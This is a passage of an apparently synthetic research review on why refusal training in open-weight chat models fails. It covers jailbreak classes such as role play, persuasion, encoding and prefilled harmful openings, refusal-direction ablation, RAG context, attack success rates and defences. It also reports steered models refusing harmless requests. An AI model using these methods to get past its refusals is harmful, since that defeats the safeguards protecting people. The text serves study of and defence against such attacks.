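# Jailbreak prompts and retrieved context as a route to harmful output from open-weight language models

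## Refusals, open weights and retrieved text: what the reader needs first

A chat model is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, which its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most developers also train their chat models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help in making a weapon. This is called refusal training. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A user can weaken such a model's refusals without changing its parameters. One way is to use a jailbreak, an input written to make the model answer a request that it was trained to refuse. The other is to add external context, which is text in the model's input from a source other than the user's question or the model itself, such as a web page or a retrieved document.

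### How a chat model learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides model development into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed much of what the text contained, including dangerous material unless the developer filtered it out first. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and it has had no particular training in declining them.

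Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that people can talk to. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Preference training comes next. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), people choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and training then rewards the model for producing output like the responses they chose.

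Instruction tuning and preference training use little data compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the post-training recipe for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 2.1 million examples for instruction tuning and 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. CoCoNot, a safety dataset, supplies 10,957 of the examples (roughly 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (roughly 1.5%).

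Refusals come in as more examples of the same kind. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the instruction-tuning stage as one quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ],  with D = D_general ∪ D_safe

x is a prompt, y is the response the developer wants, and yₜ is the token at position t in y. π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to yₜ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. D_general contains ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and D_safe contains toxic prompts with refusals as the answers. Making L small means making every token of the wanted responses more probable, and the calculation is the same for ordinary answers and refusals.

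A refusal is therefore a learned response. The formula contains no rule that forbids an answer or checks a request against a list. Training raises the probability of refusing prompts like those in D_safe, and the response to other prompts depends on how the model generalises. It generalises rather well to familiar kinds of prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which refusal pairs made up about 5% of the training examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That is a lot of protection from few examples, but it leaves about one toxic prompt in twenty that gets an unsafe response even without a jailbreak.

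Released models differ widely in how much of this training they had. According to *TuCo* (2025), the tuning data for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma included safety data, while the makers of Mistral and Vicuna tuned those models only to follow instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark when asked directly, so a jailbreak adds little against that model. The lack of safety data may explain this result, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the developers do not disclose their alignment data or procedures.

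### One sequence of tokens

A person using a chatbot sees a conversation, perhaps with a file attached, but the model receives one long string of tokens. A small piece of software called the chat template gives a role to each part of the input: the system prompt (standing instructions from the service's operator), the conversation so far, any documents and the new question. It then joins them into what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on preference training, calls a "single flat token sequence".

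Special marker tokens show where the text of one role (system, user or tool) stops and another starts. Base models are meant to take plain text without these markers, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes of its own family, and the chat versions learn what the markers mean during tuning. The markers differ between model families, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) had to record a separate pair for every model it tested.

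The model has learned to follow these markers, much as it has learned to refuse, but they do not isolate one part of the input from another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares this design to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

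*ASIDE* (2025) proposes separating instructions from data inside the model by applying a fixed rotation to the internal representation of every data token, so that later layers can distinguish the two. The method assumes that the system has already labelled each piece of text as instruction or data. This assumption is reasonable for a file that a search tool has fetched, but much weaker for a passage that a user has pasted into the middle of a question.

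### Retrieval-augmented generation, with an example

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) lists practical benefits for operators: fewer invented facts, quick updates without retraining, the use of a company's own documents, and answers that can point to a source.

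An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the process as

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

where q is the user's question and D is the set of documents that a retriever has picked from a larger collection, the corpus, as most relevant to q. The letter i stands for the instruction, for instance to answer from the documents alone. The sign ⊕ is the template that joins the parts into one input, G is the language model, and r is its response. Without retrieval the formula shrinks to r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′, and the model has only its trained-in knowledge to draw on.

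NIST illustrates the set-up with a financial assistant. The system prompt, which tells the model to be helpful and concise, is at least part of i. The user has already asked for and received the first-quarter net income of a company named ACME, and now asks for "their" operating cash flow. This second question is q. The retriever finds ACME's announcement of its quarterly results and a related financial statement, which together form D. The model uses all of this to produce the figure, r. It needs the earlier exchange to interpret "their", so a working system also has to pass along the conversation, although the formula has no letter for it.

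An and colleagues split English Wikipedia into a little over 20 million paragraphs and used a standard keyword-based ranking method to choose the top five for each question. They tested two versions of the instruction i, one restricting the model to the retrieved paragraphs and one inviting it to add what it already knew, which they regard as the two most popular arrangements in practice.

Suppose that neither ACME document mentions cash flow. A model told to use only the documents should reply that it cannot find the figure. If the question had been harmful, that reply would look much like a refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser insist on distinguishing a model that is unwilling to help from one that cannot find the answer in what it has been given, and they would count only unwillingness as safety. This distinction matters for any test of a RAG system because a poor retriever can make a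 model look safe.

An and colleagues tested whether RAG makes models safer and found that it did not. It was natural to expect that it would, because RAG answers rest on documents that people can vet, so the danger would seem to lie in someone tampering with those documents.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places models on a scale according to how much access their developers give. At the closed end, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders either have no access or use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which sometimes lets them fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The report's examples include Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1, anyone can download the weights and run them.

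Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. A fully open-source release also includes the training code, the data and a licence that lets people use, study, change and share everything, though specialists still disagree about which of these parts are essential. Llama falls short because its licence has restrictions and Meta does not publish the training code. *Olmo 3* (2025) is close to fully open because its makers released every stage, checkpoint and data point.

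The strength of a refusal depends on whether the person asking also has the weights, and hardly at all on the licence. Open training data does help researchers, who can look up exactly which refusals an Olmo model learned from but can only guess at Llama's.

### What protects a hosted model, and what survives a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can put several defences around it, with refusal training as the innermost layer. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth. If one safeguard fails, the others may still catch what it lets through.

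Guard classifiers are separate models that screen requests, documents or responses. In *Safeguarding large language models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and decides whether and how to act on them, for instance by blocking a reply. Meta's Llama Guard, a common guard classifier, is itself a language model, fine-tuned to sort requests and replies into categories of harm that the operator can define. Dong and colleagues note that its reliability is not guaranteed, since its results depend on how well it understands the categories.

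In the outermost layer, a host can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found its Claude models in use "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

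Most system-level safeguards no longer hold once someone downloads a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship a filter with an open-weight model, but anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. The developer also has no user accounts to close or central log to monitor. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells developers not to rely on system-level safeguards in their worst-case analysis.

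The remaining safeguards are those that training put into the weights, namely refusal training and the effects of any data filtering (removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it). Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". That is true of the outer layers but too strong for refusal training, because the tendency to refuse is part of the weights and keeps working until somebody removes it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with those open-weight models, describes them more carefully as following OpenAI's safety policies "by default".

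A business that offers an open-weight model as a service can rebuild the outer layers of protection around its own copy, giving its customers roughly the same protections as a closed model would. The model is more exposed to misuse when someone runs it alone and decides which protections to keep.

### Four threats

Discussions of "attacks on AI models" tend to group together people who have different goals and control different parts of the system. NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and its categories help distinguish four cases.

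| Who acts | What they control | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| A user who words a request so as to defeat refusal training | The prompt (NIST: query access) | Jailbreak |
| A user who asks for harmful help with documents alongside | The question, and often the choice of documents | Harmful request with external context |
| A third party who plants text for the model to read | Documents or web pages (NIST: resource control) | Corpus poisoning, prompt injection |
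| Someone who edits the model | The weights (NIST: model control) | Refusal removal |

The user with documents fits NIST's scheme least well. Its term "resource control" refers to an attacker who tampers with material that somebody else's system will read. Here the person asking is also the person who benefits, and need not have tampered with anything. In the tests by An and colleagues, the user asked a harmful question in plain words, and the retriever fetched whatever Wikipedia paragraphs matched it. Someone running an open-weight model at home can also choose the corpus or paste in a document by hand.

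A third party can attack the user or the operator through corpus poisoning or prompt injection. In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds harmful or false documents to the collection that the retriever searches, rather than to the data used to train a model. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page that tells a shopping assistant to recommend one product. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for attacks by the user, and Bengio and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to inputs that circumvent safeguards in general, so published figures for it do not always measure what a third party can do. Below, the term has the narrower sense of hidden instructions from a third party.

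A user who has a model's weights can edit them so that the model stops refusing, without needing a persuasive prompt. Closed models largely avoid this threat as long as their weights stay private. The threat affects how much a developer can do after release, but this report mainly covers users who leave the weights alone and work through the input, using a jailbreak, external context or both. The outcome of interest is harmful compliance, a response that gives some or all of the harmful help requested. Researchers usually have a judge, either a person or another model, label each response as safe or harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a response labeled harmful.

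## Why refusal training fails on unfamiliar inputs

Because a model learns to refuse from examples, its refusals are most dependable on requests that resemble those examples. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusals fail on other requests, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which researchers still use as a starting point. They tested both ideas by building jailbreaks based on each and trying them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, among the leading chat models in early 2023.

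### Competing objectives

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. On an ordinary question, the same answer satisfies all three objectives. A jailbreak can make them conflict by adding a harmless-looking instruction that, if followed, makes a refusal unlikely.

One attack told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. Wei and colleagues think the model complied because training had penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. They think it then went on to answer the request because refusals rarely follow such an opening in the text from which it learned language. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 22% of 32 test requests under this attack, but on only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. A second attack gave the model wording rules that prohibited the usual refusal phrases. It succeeded on 25% of the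 requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

These comparisons are good evidence for the explanation because the harmful requests stayed the same and only the added instruction changed. But the comparisons are small (22% of 32 is seven requests), and the dictated opening never worked on Claude v1.3.

If competing objectives cause these failures, making models larger should not fix them. Wei and colleagues point to OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training was the basis for GPT-4's. Its preference training penalised the model for drifting from the base model and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so safety had to compete with these penalties at any model size. The researchers suggest that a full solution may require developers to include human values in pretraining.

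### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from the web to read an unusual text encoding, and so be able to follow instructions in it, without ever seeing a refusal in that encoding. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding and asked for answers in the same encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them, compared with 3% in plain English.

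The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests. Another 91% of its responses were neither refusals nor relevant answers, apparently because it could not read the requests, so the low compliance rate cannot be credited to its safety training. The more capable model was therefore less safe here, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Each new ability lets a model understand a kind of input that safety training may not have covered. Such inputs may include uncommon languages and questions surrounded by retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called "safety-capability parity". For example, a filter cannot detect harmful content in a message it cannot decode.

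Combining the two principles worked best. The best of the 30 methods on GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests, and the best on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84%. The requests came from the developers' own safety testing, yet at least one method worked for each request on each model. On 317 new requests, the researchers tried only the top three methods, and at least one of them succeeded on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

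The results for Claude v1.3 also suggest that safety training against one kind of attack does little against others. Anthropic seems to have trained the model specifically to refuse harmful role play, and all the role-play attacks failed on it. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. But it remained vulnerable to encoded requests and to the combined attacks.

All of this evidence comes from prompts and replies. The models were closed, so Wei and colleagues could not inspect their training data or internals. They asked for replications on open models. They also counted any relevant answer as a success, whether or not its content was correct.

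Researchers still use the two causes to classify attacks, but they have made less progress on showing why a particular attack works. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a "prominent hypothesis", and tries to make it more precise by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its tests on mismatched generalisation. It hypothesises that a model can resist several techniques individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in the safety data.

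*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) repaired OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Training against a single attack helped little against others, but training against a mixture of attacks protected the model across all the attack variants tested, on harmful requests absent from the training data. Safety data may therefore not have to cover every unfamiliar input, provided it covers enough different ones. However, this result comes from one model with an unusual design, and an attacker can always look for a kind of input outside the mixture.

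### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

With open weights, researchers can compare a chat model with the base model it came from. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) to find out how far into a response safety training affects the model's output. They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the response.

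Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how much those words matter, Qi and colleagues started the Llama-2-7B base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues, so safety training could make a model look safe merely by making a few opening words more likely.

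To check whether chat models had in fact taken this shortcut, the researchers measured how much the chat model and the base model disagree at each position k of a response:

D(k) = D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<ₖ₎) )
  = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ]

Here x is a harmful request and y is a harmful answer the researchers prepared in advance. Both models receive the request and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, y₍<ₖ₎, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token v. D(k), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different.

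For both Llama and Gemma, D(k) was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without refusal training.

A simplified case shows why ordinary safety tests miss this. Let h be a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h₍>₁₎ the rest. The probability of the whole answer is π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₍>₁₎ | x, h₁). If training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0, and the model passes any test that only asks it for the answer. But if anything puts h₁ at the start of the answer, the model will produce the rest.

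Both stages of post-training allow the shortcut. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Preference training scores the model's own responses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings that training could penalise.

If refusal is shallow, any attack that gets past the opening of the response should work. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%. Shallow refusal also accounts for the success of optimised suffixes, which are strings found by a computer search for text that makes an agreeable opening more probable, and of repeated sampling, in which the model eventually misses its usual refusal by chance. It also helps explain why dictated openings,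 a case of competing objectives, work so well, since they act on the part of the response where the model mostly refuses.

The researchers then tried to make the refusal deeper. They wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", each consisting of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to minimise

0.2 · E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h₍≤ₖ₎) ] + 0.8 · E[ −log π_θ(y′ | x′) ]

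The first term raises the probability of a refusal after a harmful start. In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, to keep its normal behaviour from changing. After this training, D(k) was much higher at later positions, and attacks succeeded less often:

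| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Response begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling with varied settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling with varied settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

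After the training, the model's win rate against a reference model on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training nearly eliminated the attack it most resembles, but optimised suffixes still worked on almost one request in five, so they probably do something besides changing the opening. The experiment covered only one model, and none of these attacks tests mismatched generalisation as an encoded request does.

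Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Llama chat model on harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%, but the rate reached only 4.6% when a constraint kept the probabilities of the first five response tokens close to their original values. This strongly supports the idea that refusal depends on the opening tokens. The constraint can serve as a defence when a company runs fine-tuning for its customers, but it doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune without it.

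### Later tests of shallow refusal

Newer training methods confirm that shallowness results from how developers train models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly a staged method and standard preference training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses in three models. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 with the staged method, which also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

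*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The paper presents this as removing a single point of attack. In its own test, however, overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, which is some reason for caution, although training had also made the reply itself more resistant.

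A model whose refusal is shallow can still register harm after the first sentence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal separating harmful from harmless text grows stronger as a response gets longer. The signal is clear when researchers insert one of the special markers that open the model's turn, but weak at the tokens of the response itself. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the continued compliance to the way language models generate text, in which each token has to fit what came before. On that view, a model that has started to comply will tend to keep complying, and the danger extends beyond attacks on the opening words. The paper suggests connecting the recognition of harm to a recovery that can happen anywhere in the response.

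The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts the evidence that safety training is shallow in selected models and settings, but warns against concluding from it that post-training changes only style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### A direction for refusing

The divergence D(k) compares models' outputs, whereas *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examines activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. A token's activations at one layer define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Properties of the text, such as its language or sentiment, often correspond to directions in that space, and the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the model represents that property.

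"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) covers 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, refusal largely depends on one direction in the model's internal activations. When the researchers removed activity along that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added activity, the models refused harmless ones. For example, with the added activity, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

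Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction by running Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the end of the prompt, activity along this direction was high for the unchanged requests and for those with the random suffix, but the optimised suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. They traced part of the drop to eight attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads normally draw on the harmful request, but in the attack they drew mostly on the suffix.

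If refusal generally works this way, all successful jailbreaks should leave the refusal direction weak by the time the model begins to answer, however different they look. The suffix experiment gives this claim only limited support because it tested one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they do not know what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

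*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the template's marker tokens just after it cluster by whether the model will refuse. Without these markers, Llama3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests, down from 96.0%. In its review of this research, *Minionese* (2026) concludes that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while leaving the representation of harm in place. The same review describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, so there is no single refusal direction.

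Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested most directly whether refusal is a single direction. They used eleven sets of requests that a model should decline or tends to decline, including hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Gemma-2-9B, each set had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for several pairs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

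Yet strengthening any one of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and, in step, more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, for instance whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. When the researchers suppressed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Arditi and colleagues were thus right that one direction can control safety refusals, but this does not show that the model has only one representation of refusing.

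Other studies find that safety behaviour is also concentrated in a small share of the model's components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traces safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another study in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety. If so little of the model controls refusal, many different inputs might disrupt it.

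### Do different jailbreaks exploit the same thing?

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and running the resulting prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. Most methods did poorly, with a median success rate between 2% and 26% depending on the model. Different models were vulnerable to different methods, and one role-play method succeeded more than 90% of the time on Ministral 8B.

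The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If different jailbreaks work through the same internal features, a probe trained on some methods should also predict success with others.

The probes' accuracy on attack methods they had seen in training exceeded 80% for three models and was at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers held out one of the ten most successful methods and tested the probe on it, mean accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% for four of the five models, depending on the type of probe. For Ministral, the means were 74% to 79%. According to Kirch and colleagues, Ministral is also the only one of the five without explicit safety tuning. The probes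 may have done better on Ministral because it had less learned refusal for each attack to get around in its own way, but a single case cannot establish that.

The features that the probes found affect the models' behaviour. Pushing activations towards what a probe associated with jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful compliance, and pushing them the other way reduced it about as much as a round of safety fine-tuning. Non-linear probes gave the strongest effects, which suggests that a single linear direction misses part of what makes a jailbreak work.

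Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreak methods exploit different features, though they allow that a universal feature could exist in a form their probes cannot detect. Another possible reason for the poor transfer is that some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well on familiar attacks partly by identifying the method and predicting its usual result. This would not help with a new method, even if all successful jailbreaks shared a feature.

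Two studies from 2026 find more regularity, though they address different questions. *MechAudit-40* (2026) recorded how 40 attack mechanisms change activations across a model's layers. It then withheld each mechanism in turn and tried to identify its category from the others, which worked 82.5% of the time, against 25.0% for a strict chance baseline. Related attacks evidently change activations in similar ways. But identifying an attack's category is not the same as predicting whether the attack will succeed, and differences between categories are roughly what Kirch and colleagues would expect.

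*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts become separable in a model's early layers. This separation indicates whether a jailbreak is present, not whether it succeeds. The training and test prompts derive from the same public collection and include no optimised attacks, so the result is weak evidence about whether the separation holds for new jailbreak methods.

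### Where the accounts conflict

Shallow refusal and mismatched generalisation give different explanations of why encoded requests succeed. In the shallow account, the model begins to refuse and the attack has to get past the start of that refusal. Under mismatched generalisation, the unfamiliar form may prevent any refusal from starting, and deeper training then helps only if something later in the response reveals the harm. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with encoded requests only 9% of the time when the answer was to be in plain language, against 34% when the answer was to be in code as well. It seems that plain words in its own answer could still trigger a refusal when the encoded request had not. Deeper safety training might therefore help against some unfamiliar inputs, but less when the answer is also unfamiliar.

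Wei and colleagues supposed that a model answers an unfamiliar input without any safety considerations. But models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so the activations may still mark the request as harmful when the model complies. If they do, recognition is failing to trigger refusal, and training on more kinds of harmful request may be the wrong fix. Different attacks could well cause either failure.

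The results of Arditi and colleagues and those of Kirch and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile. The idea that jailbreaks affect the prompt's representation in different ways but all turn off the refusal direction does not easily explain them, because both groups looked at the end of the prompt. If every successful jailbreak had already weakened a common direction there, even a simple linear probe should have detected it and generalized to new attacks.

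Some jailbreaks may leave the refusal direction unchanged at that point and take effect only after the answer begins, as the work on shallow refusal suggests. The definition of success may also make the comparison less clear. Kirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response fulfilled the harmful request, and excluded vague or incoherent output. An attack that garbles the request can stop the model from refusing and still count as a failure because the model cannot interpret the request, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to interpret the encoded requests. A fairer test would record refusal and useful harmful content separately, and track the refusal direction from the end of the prompt into the first tokens of the answer, for many attacks and on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

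## The classes of jailbreak prompt

The many published jailbreaks rely on a much smaller number of weaknesses. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), count 116 jailbreaks in work published up to August 2026. Most fit into eight classes. Six describe what the user puts into the model's input: role play and false framing, persuasion, disguise, constraints on the answer, many examples, and gradual escalation. The other two, automated search and the use of an attacking model, describe how somebody finds the input, which may belong to any of the first six classes.

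Two sets of tests allow rough comparisons. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English chat model, in two-hour sessions. They labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title, ran 13 published attacks on ten models, and tested five defences on two of those models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They score a defence as

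ν = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. If a defence cuts an attack's success from 40% to 10%, then ν is 75%. Mia and colleagues also report a "defence success rate", but theirs is the plain share of harmful requests that the system handles safely. Against an attack that only ever worked 2% of the time, a useless defence would score 98% on their measure and 0% on ν. The percentages below for attacks that a defence stopped are values of ν.

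### Role play, false framing and persuasion

In role play, the user asks the model to answer as a character, such as a criminal or an AI without restrictions. In false framing, the user presents the request as part of a story, a game or a research project. The harmful request usually stays readable, but refusing it also means breaking character or declining a task that looks harmless. The class therefore mainly exploits competing objectives.

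Users passed role-play prompts around online, and no single paper introduced the technique. According to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), Shen and colleagues later analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts and identified 131 communities. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which extracted tactics from logs of real conversations with chatbots, lists role play and fictional characters among the most common themes. Role play and false framing appeared in 51.0% of the Rome students' conversations and succeeded in 15.1% of those, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked. These rates are only a rough guide, because the students had nine tasks, some as mild as getting the model to reveal a secret word, and one task was far easier than the rest.

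Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply, such as evidence, flattery, urgency or the word of an expert. The first broad study that the surveys cite, Zeng et al. (2024), sorts forty persuasion techniques into thirteen strategies. Giarrusso and colleagues think persuasion works because models learn patterns of social influence from the human dialogue in their training data. A user can also claim authority over the model itself, for instance by saying that it is running in administrator mode. The model cannot check such claims, but they did worse in the challenge (11.0%) than ordinary persuasion (14.4%).

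Both classes need only a chat window. A common defence is a safety reminder in the system prompt. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a reminder stopped 94% of otherwise successful persuasion attacks on Llama but only 1% on Mistral, probably because Mistral had less safety training for the reminder to reinforce. Mia and colleagues describe another defence, backtranslation, which reconstructs the likely request from the model's response and judges that request instead of the original prompt. If the reconstruction is good, the story or flattery in the original prompt doesn't affect the judgment.

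### Disguise by encoding, language or euphemism

In this class, the user disguises the request without changing its meaning. They may use a cipher, a language with little training data, misspelt or split words, ASCII art, or euphemisms ("coded language" is another common theme in *WildTeaming at Scale*). This is the clearest example of mismatched generalisation.

In 2023, several groups described ways to disguise harmful requests. Wei and colleagues tested encodings and explained why disguises work, Kang and colleagues described obfuscation and splitting a request into parts for the model to reassemble, and Deng and colleagues had harmful prompts translated into nine languages. These methods also require only a chat window.

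On Minerva, disguise had the lowest success rate of any family of techniques, at 9.4%. A model with 7 billion parameters may have had trouble reading the disguised requests, though the challenge did not test this. Xu and colleagues found that one cipher attack succeeded 9.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42.5% on the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But it succeeded only 0.5% of the time on o1-mini, a model trained to reason about safety rules before it answers, so a capable model need not have this weakness.

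A defence against disguised requests has to respond to their meaning, and the available guards do this unevenly. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a guard that classifies the model's internal activations stopped every successful cipher attack on Llama and Mistral, but only 49% of translation attacks on Llama and 20% on Mistral. Llama Guard, which classifies text, stopped 72% and 87% of the translation attacks, but missed most of the successful cipher attacks on Llama. An operator worried about disguise in general would probably want both kinds of guard.

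### Constraints on how the answer begins or looks

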